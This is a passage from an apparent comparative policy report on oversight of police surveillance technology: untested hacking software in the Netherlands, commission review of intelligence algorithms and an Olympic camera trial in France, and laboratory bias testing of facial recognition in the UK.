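Only the updates make the product hard to test. The supplier's access is a reason to fail it, because the decree requires that outsiders cannot read or change the data. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid had already concluded in its report on 2020 that the product demonstrably did not meet the technical requirements. Van Uden and van den Eeden also considered that the supplier's access alone would have prevented approval. The exception for untestable tools was therefore applied to a product that would have failed testing. By 2022, in the Inspectorate's words, the exception had become standard practice.

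The police tried to limit the risk by contract. The supplier agreed not to look at the data and to log in only with permission. But the police could not enforce this technically or check whether the company complied, and they could not rule out that suspects' phones were connected to one of its servers. During the passage of the law, the minister had told Parliament that such connections would not happen. DIGIT answered that no supplier would risk its reputation and income by breaking the agreement. That is a reasonable argument, but it is weaker because the police would have had trouble detecting a breach.

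Other checks on the company were mostly paperwork. In 2019 the police asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD to screen it, under a procedure that treated four weeks of silence as no objection, and received no reply. Ministers had also promised not to buy from firms that sell to dubious regimes, and the police checked this by asking the company for a statement. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid questioned the value of a statement that nobody verifies. The police asked the company for a new statement in late 2022.

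Instead of the test, DIGIT tried the product on its own devices. The inspectors saw limited value in this. The product changed so often that DIGIT usually ended up using a different version from the one it had tried, and the files did not explain what a failed item meant for a planned search or who decided about it. Detectives also compared the data with other evidence, such as the contents of the phone once they had seized it. This may well be the best available proof that the data are genuine, but the police can't compare the data with the phone if they never get hold of it, and the comparison can't reveal whether the supplier has also read the data. The Inspectorate did not examine these checks.

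### When software counts as manual work

The testing rule covers only technical tools, so a search that officers carry out by hand needs no approval. In 2020 DIGIT and the prosecution service agreed to count a search as manual if an officer has to take part in finding, recording or sending the data. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid objected that this did not fit the decree, whose explanatory notes treat even a partly hand-operated script as a tool that needs testing.

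In two situations in 2022, DIGIT used software that met every part of the decree's definition of a technical tool except that an officer transferred the data by hand, so the prosecutor classed the search as manual. Automatic transfer would have brought the software under the testing rule. When the inspectors asked why DIGIT had designed it this way, the team could not answer. In a similar situation, the prosecutor had classed such software as a technical tool, but one whose nature ruled out testing.

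There may have been good technical reasons for the design, and DIGIT has to justify a manual search more fully in the case file. Van Uden and van den Eeden report that DIGIT was considering manual searches more often than in its early days. But the same people who wanted to use the software also decided whether it needed a test. The Inspectorate asked the legislature for one clear definition of the term. The procurator general at the Supreme Court, who supervises prosecutors, also recommended a particular reading of it at the end of 2022.

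### The police case against the rules

DIGIT regarded the testing regime as a serious obstacle, and its objections have some merit. The regime suits physical devices, such as tracking beacons, better than software, which changes constantly. The law allows hacking only when the need is urgent, but a test takes four weeks and may have to be repeated. By the time the testers approve a tool, an update to the suspect's device may have made the tool useless. Some of the requirements could also make a tool easier for a suspect to notice.

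The testers were applying the decree, which requires a tool to meet every requirement or have a substitute safeguard for any it doesn't meet. DIGIT wanted them to ask how much risk each shortcoming creates. It also wanted to build tools from standard components that the testers had already approved, so that only the new parts would need testing. The testers treated each altered tool as a new one, because a small change in software can affect the whole. DIGIT thought one or two weeks should be enough for testing.

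Both sides have a point, and access to source code might have reduced their disagreement. People at the Inspectorate suggested to van Uden and van den Eeden that the testers could review the code after a small change instead of running the full test. The Inspectorate also noted in its 2021 report that source code could make some tests more efficient and give more certainty. This works for tools that DIGIT writes itself, but for the commercial product the supplier would have to cooperate, and it had no reason to while the police were buying the product anyway.

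Swiss law allows the authorities to use hacking software only if they can examine its source code. This could prevent the police from using a product whose maker refuses to share its code. Germany adjusts its testing to the software's risk, which is closer to what DIGIT asked for. This keeps more products available, but the tester still has to know enough about a product to estimate its risk, which was the difficulty with the Dutch product.

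Parliament had also tried to limit the use of commercial products by having the police buy a separate licence for each case, to avoid feeding the market in undisclosed software flaws. The police used the product so often that by the time of the evaluation they had paid more than twice its purchase price, an estimated few million euros. The Inspectorate observed that the rule may have stimulated the market it was meant to restrain.

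### Prosecutors and courts

DIGIT argued that a tool without full approval need not be a problem, since the police could account for it in court and the judge could decide what the evidence was worth.

Van Uden and van den Eeden doubted this. As far as they knew, no trial judge had yet examined a single use of the power. Some cases would never reach one, because the police had no suspect or had found too little. In the cases they studied closely, the searches had mostly produced leads rather than evidence for a conviction, so courts had less reason to examine the software. They also questioned whether courts had enough technical expertise. DIGIT did not intend to answer questions in court about the commercial product, since the answers might reveal its methods.

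Members of Parliament had raised the same concerns while the law was being made. The answer then was to have the Inspectorate supervise the whole system, including cases that never come to trial.

That answer was incomplete, because the Inspectorate supervises the police and not the prosecution service. A prosecutor had decided to leave the commercial product untested, and the Inspectorate stressed each time that it could not judge that decision. The prosecutor attached to DIGIT went further and argued that nearly everything the team does falls under a prosecutor's authority, so the Inspectorate has no say over it. The Inspectorate replied that this would leave it with almost nothing to supervise. The procurator general does supervise prosecutors and had been studying their use of the hacking power since 2019. The Inspectorate could pass on suspected breaches by prosecutors, but did not do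 so in 2020 or 2021.

Very few people in the prosecution service had the knowledge to make these decisions. DIGIT's section there had one prosecutor and one legal secretary, and the other officials and judges involved relied on their technical advice. So the person who could exempt a tool from testing was also the main adviser to those who approved its use.

### Four reports with many of the same faults

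The Inspectorate could recommend improvements but had no power to stop a search or forbid a tool. The police did act on some of its findings. In 2020, the logs were incomplete in every case in which DIGIT had collected data. They improved during 2021, worsened at the start of 2022 because of technical problems, and were complete for the rest of that year after DIGIT introduced a new recording system. The officers' written journals also became more detailed.

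Other faults recurred every year. DIGIT could not show that its information security met the police's own standards, and it had no working system of internal quality control. Officers from outside the core technical team may take part only if the police appoint them for a particular case, but in 2021 and 2022 the police appointed most of them retrospectively, in the following January. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that after four years the police were still not following various rules adequately, and that many of its findings were the same as in its first three reports.

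Some of this was deliberate. According to van Uden and van den Eeden, DIGIT had decided to ignore certain findings because it considered the rules behind them unworkable. The Inspectorate held that only the legislature could decide whether a rule was workable, and kept reporting the breaches. The evaluators called this a stalemate and wondered what would happen if the police did nothing about a finding. Judging by the four reports, ignoring findings had few consequences.

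In its 2022 report, published in 2023, the Inspectorate asked the minister to take a position on changing the rules. Until the minister did so, the Inspectorate would look only at logging and record-keeping, information security and internal control. It suspended its work on everything else, including the testing of tools and the use of commercial software.

The minister replied on 7 December 2023 with six possible directions for change. One concerned the supervision itself and DIGIT's need for its own quality system. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2023* (2024) records that the reply had not led to any change in the legal rules by May 2024. For 2023 the Inspectorate had stopped checking every search against the law, because its findings had been much the same each year and the rules had not changed. It focused instead on the quality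 system that DIGIT was building so that the police could detect and correct their own mistakes.

The change can be defended. Parliament had always meant the Inspectorate to supervise the system as a whole and to rely partly on the police's own controls. The Inspectorate had inspected individual cases so intensively only because those controls did not exist. Another report with the same findings would probably have achieved little. But the change ended outside inspection of police searches before the police had put anything in its place. It also ended the yearly count of tested and untested tools, which appears in neither of the next two reports.

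The police made slow progress on the quality system. They hired two full-time employees for it in 2024, and the Inspectorate found DIGIT's culture open enough for people to admit mistakes. By February 2025 the team had completed three of seven planned phases, about four months late, and had done little on information security. Many of its staff, who are mostly technical specialists, did not know the legal rules well enough to check their own work. The Inspectorate expected a first working version by the end of 2025. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2024* (2025), which did not examine individual cases, warned the police that the delay could prolong a period of limited internal control and no outside supervision of cases or information security.

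In 2024 DIGIT again entered a device other than the one named in the order. The team quickly discovered the mistake, took measures and reported it to the Inspectorate, although police policy did not yet require such reports. That is better than in 2020, when inspectors had to find two of the four mismatches themselves. But no outsider now examines the cases, so the Inspectorate would learn of such a mistake only if DIGIT noticed it and chose to report it.

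## France: reviewing surveillance algorithms before they run

The French prime minister has to authorise each algorithm that the intelligence services want to run over the country's communications data, after consulting an independent oversight commission, the Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR). The services have no exemption like the one that let Dutch detectives avoid the test of their hacking software by having a prosecutor declare it untestable. The commission also gets involved much earlier than the Dutch testers did, discussing an algorithm with its designers while they are still building it.

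Around the 2024 Paris Olympics, French police and transport operators also tested software that scans security camera footage for events such as intrusions or fires. A temporary committee evaluated the trial and published its findings.

### What the algorithms search for

The algorithm technique, which parliament introduced in July 2015, starts with connection data passing through telecom networks (records of who contacted whom, when and how) rather than with a suspect, as most surveillance does. Jourda (2026), in *Avis*, the Senate law committee's report on a bill that later changed the rules, explains that it aims to find suspicious behaviour by people the services don't yet know. The CNCTR calls the technique an exception to the principle of targeted, individual surveillance.

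The programs seem fairly simple. Jourda describes them as finite sets of instructions that draw on the services' operational experience, and one parameter might be a list of phone numbers of interest. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a group of members of both houses that follows intelligence policy, saw the parameters of some of the algorithms and rejected the idea that the algorithms are a "black box". Written rules are easier to review than a trained face recognition model, so the French experience may make a certifier's job under the AI Act look easier than it would be.

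Eight algorithms have gone into service since 2017, and six were still running in May 2026. Each takes about 18 months to design and needs many staff. Two started in 2025, and the delegation expected more in 2026. It found the results uneven, since some algorithms had fallen short of the services' hopes, but thought it too early for firm conclusions. Nine years is a long time to go without them, though parliament had widened the permitted purposes only in 2024 and had changed several times which data the algorithms could use.

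### From request to identification

Only six specialised services, including the domestic service DGSI and the foreign service DGSE, may request an algorithm. The Groupement interministériel de contrôle (GIC), an office under the prime minister, runs the algorithm and holds the data.

The service first submits its purpose, its reasons and the algorithm's design parameters. The full commission then considers whether the algorithm is necessary and proportionate. Under *Loi n° 2026-791* (2026), which rewrote the procedure in August, the commission has 30 days, or 45 if the algorithm uses full web addresses. The previous limit was 72 hours, and Jourda reports that the commission did not meet it for algorithms. The government's first draft of the new law allowed seven days, but the government lengthened the period on the advice of the Conseil d'État, which is both the highest administrative court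 and the government's legal adviser on bills.

Jourda warns against exaggerating the change, because the commission already knows an algorithm well by the time the formal request arrives. The new rule for when the commission misses its deadline matters more. Previously, the law treated its opinion as delivered, and the prime minister could go ahead. Now the prime minister can still sign the authorisation, but the GIC can't start the algorithm until the Conseil d'État has ruled.

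A first authorisation lasts two months, and each renewal lasts four. To renew, the service has to report how many detections the algorithm made and how relevant they were. The commission has seven days to respond.

When the algorithm flags something, the service must request a second authorisation to learn whose data it is, and the commission gives another opinion. If the prime minister or a delegate agrees, the GIC identifies the person and collects the related data. The service can use the data for 60 days, after which the law requires their destruction. Data that triggered no alert must be destroyed immediately.

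This second step also tests the algorithm while it runs. If the algorithm flagged far too many people, the commission would receive a flood of requests and notice the problem before officers had seen any names. The step is less useful for catching an algorithm that flags a modest number of the wrong people, unless somebody checks afterwards what became of each alert.

### When the commission objects

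A negative opinion from the commission doesn't bind the prime minister. If the prime minister authorises the algorithm anyway, the commission refers the matter to a specialised panel of the Conseil d'État, and the algorithm can't run until the panel rules. The law lets the prime minister order other surveillance techniques to start immediately in an emergency, but not algorithms.

Under the *Code de la sécurité intérieure*, however, the judge, whether the panel, its president or a single delegated member, has to rule within 24 hours. The commission may have spent 45 days on the same algorithm, after months of discussion with its designers. In one day, a judge can check the legal reasoning but is unlikely to examine the design, and would presumably depend heavily on the commission's account of it.

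### What the commission can see

The law gives the commission "permanent, complete and direct" access to the algorithms. It doesn't mention source code, but complete access presumably includes it. Until this summer, the commission's legal right to see data covered only what the GIC had collected after an alert. It had no express right to see the much larger body of data that the algorithm searched. The 2026 law grants that right.

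The services may not read the data an algorithm searches, but Jourda notes that this ban covers only the copy the algorithm uses. A service can still obtain some of the same connection data through another surveillance technique if it gets a separate authorisation.

France also had to decide when a change to a running algorithm makes it a new one, a question on which Dutch police and testers had disagreed. The services notify the commission of every change, however small, and the two sides have agreed which changes also need a new opinion. The National Assembly wanted the law to require the full procedure for important changes. The Senate removed this provision, arguing that a service tracking a cyberattack shouldn't have to wait 45 days to update a list of web addresses, and the final law left it out. The current arrangement is sensible as long as the commission and the services agree, but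 it is a working practice, and Jourda leaves any dispute about its limits to the courts.

A shortage of staff could undermine all of this. In 2021 the commission told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale that it had about fifteen legal and technical staff. In 2024 it gave 14,316 opinions on phone taps. It also gave 5,715 on collecting data from computers and phones, more than twice as many as in 2020. Its president told Jourda that the commission considered itself at the limit of its capacity and that more algorithms would make this worse. The commission may not have time to use its new right to inspect the searched data.

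### Wider powers and a constitutional ruling

In July 2021 Parliament made the technique permanent and allowed the algorithms to use full web addresses (URLs). The services had argued in 2020 that the technique's results were limited partly because the algorithms could analyse too few kinds of data. The government's impact study for the 2026 bill added that connection data came mostly from traditional telephony, while most communication had moved to the internet. In July 2024 a law against foreign interference extended the technique, until July 2028, from terrorism to national defence and foreign interference. A 2025 law on drug trafficking was to add organised crime.

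On 12 June 2025, the Constitutional Council struck out the new law's extension of the algorithms to organised crime. Because the new article amended existing rules, the Council could examine those too, and it struck out the use of URLs, which parliament had allowed in 2021. A URL shows where a connection went, but it can also reveal what someone read or searched for. The Council objected that parliament had authorised large-scale automated analysis of such data without setting criteria for which URLs the algorithms could use.

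The commission contributed indirectly to this outcome. In January 2016 it had classed URLs as "mixed" data, which reveal both the route of a communication and some of its content, and the Council later objected for the same reason. But the commission could only advise on individual algorithms. Removing the legal basis for a whole category of data required a constitutional challenge by opposition members of parliament.

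According to the official commentary on the decision, parliament had to set the limits itself, and even good supervision by the CNCTR could not make up for a law without criteria. This matters for certifying police AI because a certifier can only apply the requirements it has.

The services went without URLs for 14 months. The August 2026 law restored them in three cases: when the address leads to material related to a threat, when there are serious reasons to think the resource it leads to is being used for a threat, and when its technical features may reveal a threat. Jourda considers this enough to satisfy the Council. The law is tighter than before, but the second case could include revealing keywords in a search engine query, so the commission will still have to decide which words are revealing enough.

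The same law added organised crime as a purpose after all, but only for drug and arms trafficking and related offences. It extended the experimental purposes by a year, to July 2029. The government must report to parliament on these purposes by January 2029, and only the parliamentary delegation will receive a version that describes the algorithms.

### How much influence early access gives

The commission says it examines each proposed algorithm closely and goes back and forth with the GIC and the service to adjust its parameters, and sometimes the underlying model. No law requires the services to involve the commission at this stage. If the account is right, this is probably when the commission has the most effect. An engineer can easily change a parameter in the sixth month of design, but a refusal after 18 months of work would cause difficulties for everyone involved, including the commission,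 which has to keep working with the service.

The parliamentary delegation supports this account. Its members talked to the commission, saw some of the parameters and concluded that the early dialogue makes the settings safer. Muriel Jourda's Senate report reaches much the same view, but the two findings are not independent. Jourda also chaired the delegation, and her report relies on the commission's own written answers to describe the dialogue.

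Outsiders have little to check it against. The figure of eight algorithms covers only those that went into service. It doesn't show how many proposals the commission rejected or had redesigned, or how many the services dropped because they expected an objection. Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026) reported in June that the government had sent an assessment of the anti-terrorism algorithms to the chairs of parliament's law and defence committees. The chairs can ask better questions than the public, but they are still insiders, so Kniep and colleagues' doubts about the "ring of secrecy" apply to them too.

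Opposition members of the Assemblée nationale call the technique automated mass collection of connection data. The commission replies that it isn't mass surveillance, because the services don't learn what large numbers of identifiable people are doing. Each side is describing a different stage. Computers under the prime minister's control process data from many people, and officers see the data of a few. The commission's distinction is reassuring only if the GIC destroys the unflagged data and keeps the services away from it, and the public has to rely on the commission to check this.

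Secrecy doesn't explain all of this, because the commission could publish how many algorithms it examined, how many negative opinions it gave and how many alerts proved relevant without disclosing any parameters. The services already compile detection figures for every renewal. With only six algorithms, an adversary might learn something even from totals, but would learn very little from figures covering several years.

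Early involvement also creates a risk that the commission will end up reviewing its own work. It helps to shape an algorithm, gives an opinion on it and then supervises its use. If some settings turn out badly, the commission may have suggested them itself. Sending contested cases to the Conseil d'État doesn't help much, because the commission has no reason to contest a case when it is satisfied with its own advice.

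### Cameras at the Olympics

By contrast, the evaluators of the Olympic camera trial could publish their findings but had no power to refuse a system.

A law of 19 May 2023 allowed the trial, which covered sports and cultural events well beyond the Games. The software doesn't recognise faces. It alerts an operator when it detects one of eight kinds of event, such as a crowd that is too dense or an abandoned bag. The law's main safeguards were a decree issued after the data protection authority, the CNIL, had given its opinion, training rules for the staff who receive alerts, and a public evaluation. A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale, which would have extended a similar scheme to shops, copied these safeguards. The law also required an administrative authority to attest that the software met the legal requirements before anyone used it. The state chose the suppliers by tender, and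 Wintics and Videtics were among the winners. The Paris police, the rail and metro operators SNCF and RATP, and the city of Cannes used the software.

The software passed these checks, but its performance varied widely by task. An evaluation committee led by Christian Vigouroux found it broadly satisfactory at detecting people in forbidden areas, movement in the wrong direction and high crowd density. Results were uncertain for sudden crowd movements and uneven for abandoned objects and firearms. Detection of fires and of people who had fallen was very unsatisfactory.

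The tasks that worked mostly involve counting people or detecting that someone has crossed a line. The others require the software to interpret an ambiguous scene or recognise something so rare that a trial offers few real examples. The committee also found that performance depended on how well the users and the supplier had calibrated the system beforehand, that relevant detection zones were hard to define, and that operators couldn't see what had triggered an alert.

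Calibration makes certification difficult because how well the software works depends on where an operator later draws a zone on the screen. The AI Act requires the provider to supply a system that can perform, but the certificate comes before most of this local work. A certifier could require trials at representative sites, or approve each function separately so that a poor fire detector is not approved along with a good crowd counter.

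### What parliament did with the findings

In early 2025 the Sénat concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the software or abandoning it, but it saw reasons to continue the trial. Users had unanimously praised the technology, and the committee had concluded that the trial's design did not infringe public liberties. The praise is weak evidence because it came from organisations that had chosen to use the software. The finding on liberties is stronger evidence, but it concerns only the trial's design and can't make up for poor detection.

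Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's human rights commission, recalls that both the evaluation committee and members of parliament thought the software had not contributed significantly to the security of the 2024 Games. A member of the Assemblée nationale working on the 2030 Winter Games blamed a lack of time, which had affected both the choice of software and its configuration. This is a fair excuse, and a reason to start earlier next time.

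In the spring of 2025, Parliament tried to extend the trial through a transport security bill. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it was unrelated to the bill. The government then added an extension until 2027 to the 2030 Games bill in the Assemblée nationale.

This summer a public order law known as RIPOST, which the Sénat (2026) lists as law 2026-798, extended the trial again and widened it. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that campaigns against the technology, describes the changes. The trial now runs until 2030. Police can use the software beyond particular events, around buildings and public places that face an especially high risk of terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. A ministerial order will list the buildings. Each authorisation can last up to three months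 instead of a few weeks, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists.

Extending an inconclusive trial was reasonable, but widening its scope before the weak functions had improved is harder to defend. La Quadrature du Net argues that successive small extensions have made the technology effectively permanent, and the experiment's seven-year length lends some weight to that. In September 2026 the group pointed out that nobody yet knew which companies would supply the software, who would check them, or whether the evaluation committee would be reappointed.

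## The United Kingdom: public testing of police facial recognition

Face matching is easier to test than the French software that looked for fires or fallen people, because a tester who knows whose face is in each photograph also knows the right answer. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, has tested several police systems this way, and its figures are now public. The AI Act doesn't bind British police, and no British authority has to approve a face-matching system before they use it. A bad test result therefore changes something only if it reaches someone able and willing to act on it.

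Police use facial recognition in three ways. In a retrospective search, made after a crime, they compare a picture from a security camera or phone with stored photographs. In live recognition, the software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. In an officer-initiated check, an officer photographs someone in the street with a phone to find out who they are. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live recognition by March 2026. Every force can run retrospective searches.

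### Who can order what

| Body | Who appoints or controls it | What it can order over facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| National Physical Laboratory | The government owns it, and customers such as the Home Office and the police commission the tests | Nothing |
| Information Commissioner | The Crown, on the government's recommendation | Can demand information, audit a force, make it change or stop its use of personal data, and fine it |
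| Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | The Home Secretary | Nothing, but advises and reports |
| His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) | The Crown, on the Home Secretary's advice | Nothing, but inspects forces and makes recommendations |

Only the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can make a force stop using facial recognition. The Home Office, the interior ministry, is involved in much of the other oversight. It buys the national face-matching software and commissioned the laboratory's tests of it, and its minister appoints the camera commissioner. The chief inspector's annual report, HMICFRS's *State of Policing*, also goes to the Home Secretary, although the inspector describes its assessment as independent.

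### The Bridges judgment

A court imposed the first real constraint on police use of live facial recognition. South Wales Police used the technology about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, according to Doyle Clayton's *Court of Appeal* (2020). The watchlists included crime suspects and people wanted on warrants. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged two of these uses and the force's continuing use of the software. He lost in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

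The judges held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient. They rejected the argument that the use of the cameras had been disproportionate.

The third successful ground concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. As Law Gazette reported, the court found that the force had not done enough to make sure the software was free of racial or gender bias. The judges found that the force had never tried to check for bias, either directly or through independent verification, though they did not find that the software was biased. The maker had refused to disclose its training data. The court accepted that a company might want to keep such data secret, but held that this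 did not release the police from their duty.

South Wales Police had also pointed out that an officer looks at every match before anyone acts on it. The court did not think this was enough to meet the duty, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

After Bridges, a police force has to find out whether its software treats groups differently. The judgment doesn't set an acceptable error rate or specify what a force must do if it finds a difference.

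### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Face-matching software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores how similar any two faces are. The police choose a threshold, and the system reports only pairs that score above it. Scores from different products are not comparable, so a threshold of 0.6 in one system may be stricter than 0.8 in another.

Testers measure errors with two sets of searches. In the first, the person in the submitted picture also has a photograph in the database. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return the right person, and the other searches are missed matches. In the second, the person has no photograph in the database, so any result is wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return somebody. Testers calculate both rates for each ethnic group, sex and age band, and check whether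 the differences are larger than chance would produce.

The false positive rate is measured per search, or per person walking past a camera. The system compares each face with every face in the database or watchlist, so the rate rises as the list grows and includes more possible lookalikes.

### The 2023 tests

In August 2021, a year after Bridges, the Metropolitan Police in London received Home Office research money to test the accuracy and fairness of its facial recognition software. National Physical Laboratory (2023) records that the laboratory won the contract at the end of that year to evaluate all three uses for the Metropolitan and South Wales police. The software tested was NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC.

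The test photographs show 401 volunteers. The adults came from agencies for actors and extras, and the under-18s came from the police cadets. Some pictures imitate custody photographs, and the others are phone pictures, snapshots and selfies. The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 real custody photographs to fill the database, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

For live recognition at a threshold of 0.6 or above, the software recognised 89 per cent of the people it should have and wrongly flagged 0.017 per cent of the others, about one passer-by in 6,000. These figures come from a police statement reproduced in Security Matters. The magazine also reports that the laboratory found no demographic variation for the other two uses. For live recognition, this depended on the setting, and the police's summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing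 of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), identifies settings at which the differences between groups were not significant.

How useful an alert is depends as much on where the police put the van as on the algorithm. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past the cameras in a day and that ten of them are on the watchlist. The software will find about nine of the ten. At a false positive rate of one in 6,000, it will also flag about 17 people who are not on the list (100,000 × 0.00017). An officer who acts on one of these 26 alerts will stop the wrong person about two times in three. If the police choose a place where 100 wanted people pass, the same software produces 89 correct alerts and 17 wrong ones.

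### Searching the Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the National Physical Laboratory's test of the search tool. The laboratory tested the tool, which is made by Cognitec, with the photographs from the earlier study. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not, according to its full report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

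With no threshold, the tool put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns somebody in every search for a person who isn't in the database. The table gives the laboratory's rates at five thresholds and applies them to one month of searches, assuming that half of the 25,000 pictures show people in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned when the right one is absent | Searches a month with only wrong results | Missed matches a month |
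|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | about 4,100 | about 25 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | about 1,600 | about 60 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | about 340 | about 125 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | about 25 | about 325 |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | none | about 1,000 |

Raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes about 340 wrong results but also removes nearly 900 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong result does, which a laboratory can't measure.

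Real searches are harder than the test searches. The volunteers' faces were sharp and fully visible, while many of the images police submit come from security cameras and social media. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test one, so the true false positive rate at 0.80 could be well above the test's 2.7 per cent. If every extra photograph added the same risk, the rate would exceed 90 per cent, but that is unrealistic because in 2024 only 56 per cent of real searches returned any match under the setting police normally used. At 0.90, the test produced no false positives in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be about one in 1,300, or somewhat higher because the pictures show only 401 people.

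The averages hide large differences between groups.

| Group | Wrong person returned, threshold 0.80 | Right person found, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
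| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% | 92.1% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% | 91.4% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women who weren't in the database wrongly returned a match about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for white women. Newspapers reported this as a hundredfold difference, but the exact ratio is unreliable. The figure for white women seems to come from a single wrong search, and the rate for Black women could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 per cent. Still, the gap between white volunteers and the rest is far too large to be due to chance.

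A stricter threshold also affects groups differently. At 0.90 the wrong results disappear, but the tool misses 13 per cent of Black people who are in the database and only 2 per cent of Asian people. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but not the victim of the crime or the family of a missing person whom police are trying to identify.

A wrong result puts people whose custody photographs are on file at risk. The wrong candidates usually share the ethnicity and sex of the person in the submitted picture, so the effect also depends on whom the police are searching for. The laboratory estimated who the top wrong candidates would be, at a threshold of 0.70, if the submitted pictures matched the ethnic and gender mix of people arrested in England and Wales. White men were 69 per cent of those arrested but would be 29 per cent of the top wrong candidates. The shares were 7 and 27 per cent for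 Asian men, and 1 and 9 per cent for Black women. The laboratory also noted that the mix of people in the submitted pictures can have a larger effect than the algorithm's own bias.

### Who knew, and when

The Home Office published this report on 4 December 2025, together with a consultation on new laws for facial recognition. According to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025), the report came out hours after the policing minister had praised the technology.

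Officials had known for much longer. When the database got its current algorithm in 2021, the number of correct matches rose sevenfold, but Home Office tests a year later found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on internal police documents, that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's review in September 2024. The review found that the tool was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under.

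The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, quickly raised the threshold to a level at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged both the reduction in bias and what it called a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness.

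The complaint deserves more scrutiny than it seems to have received, because a count of leads includes the wrong ones. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 found the right person 92 per cent of the time. If police pictures were as good as the laboratory's and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, about three-quarters of the original leads must have pointed only to the wrong people. If police pictures were much worse, many of the lost leads may have been correct, but then the laboratory's accuracy figures don't describe real searches. Wilding and Boffey report only the total number of leads, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributed to the drop.

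The Home Office and the police refused to tell the journalists which threshold they were using, but the Home Office's summary strongly suggests it was about 0.80 or below. The summary reports that the tool finds a true match in over 99 per cent of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the tool reaches that rate only at those thresholds, where the differences between groups are large.

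The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, shows that the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, some 14 months after the police chiefs, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing. In August 2025 the ICO had completed its first audit of police facial recognition, covering South Wales and neighbouring Gwent. Computer Weekly reports that the two forces agreed the scope beforehand, that it included fairness and accuracy, and that the ICO found a high level of assurance. The ICO did not yet know about the bias in the national tool, which both forces could use.

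In 2025 the police inspectorate also urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check an investigation's images against the database before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. By then, police chiefs had known of the bias for months.

The ICO can demand any of these documents, but it must first know they exist. Nobody seems to have had a clear duty to send it the results. The laboratory reports to its customer, in this case the Home Office, which had bought the tool, ran it and chose when to publish. The camera commissioner, William Webster, told Wilding and Boffey that meaningful oversight requires timely publication of research and that regulators should be told promptly about known risks of bias.

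### The police and Home Office case

The Home Office's main argument is that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator reviews the results and passes on only the matches they confirm. An investigating officer then reviews the picture again and looks for other evidence. Police treat a match as intelligence that may start an inquiry, not as evidence.

If these checks work, a low threshold makes sense. An operator can dismiss a wrong face in a minute, but a missed match may leave a rapist unidentified. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. After the findings came out, police leaders reissued the training and guidance, and the Home Office asked HMICFRS to inspect how forces use the tool.

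Two police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces locally, concluded in a statement from their association, the APCC, that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. DIGIT reports that the commissioners knew of no individual whom it had harmed but attributed this more to luck than to design. The absence of reported arrests is also weak evidence, because such reports depend on forces noticing their mistakes and passing them on. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match.

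The database also used an old version of the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec released that version in 2020, has updated it several times since, and says later versions reduced the bias. The Home Office faced a choice between more leads and less bias partly because it had not upgraded.

The laboratory deliberately tested only the algorithm and left out the human checks. There were therefore no published test results for human review, on which the police's main argument rested. The Court of Appeal had already doubted in Bridges that human review was enough. Such review is probably least reliable where it matters most, because the wrong faces that the software scores highly look most like the suspect.

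### Inspections in 2026

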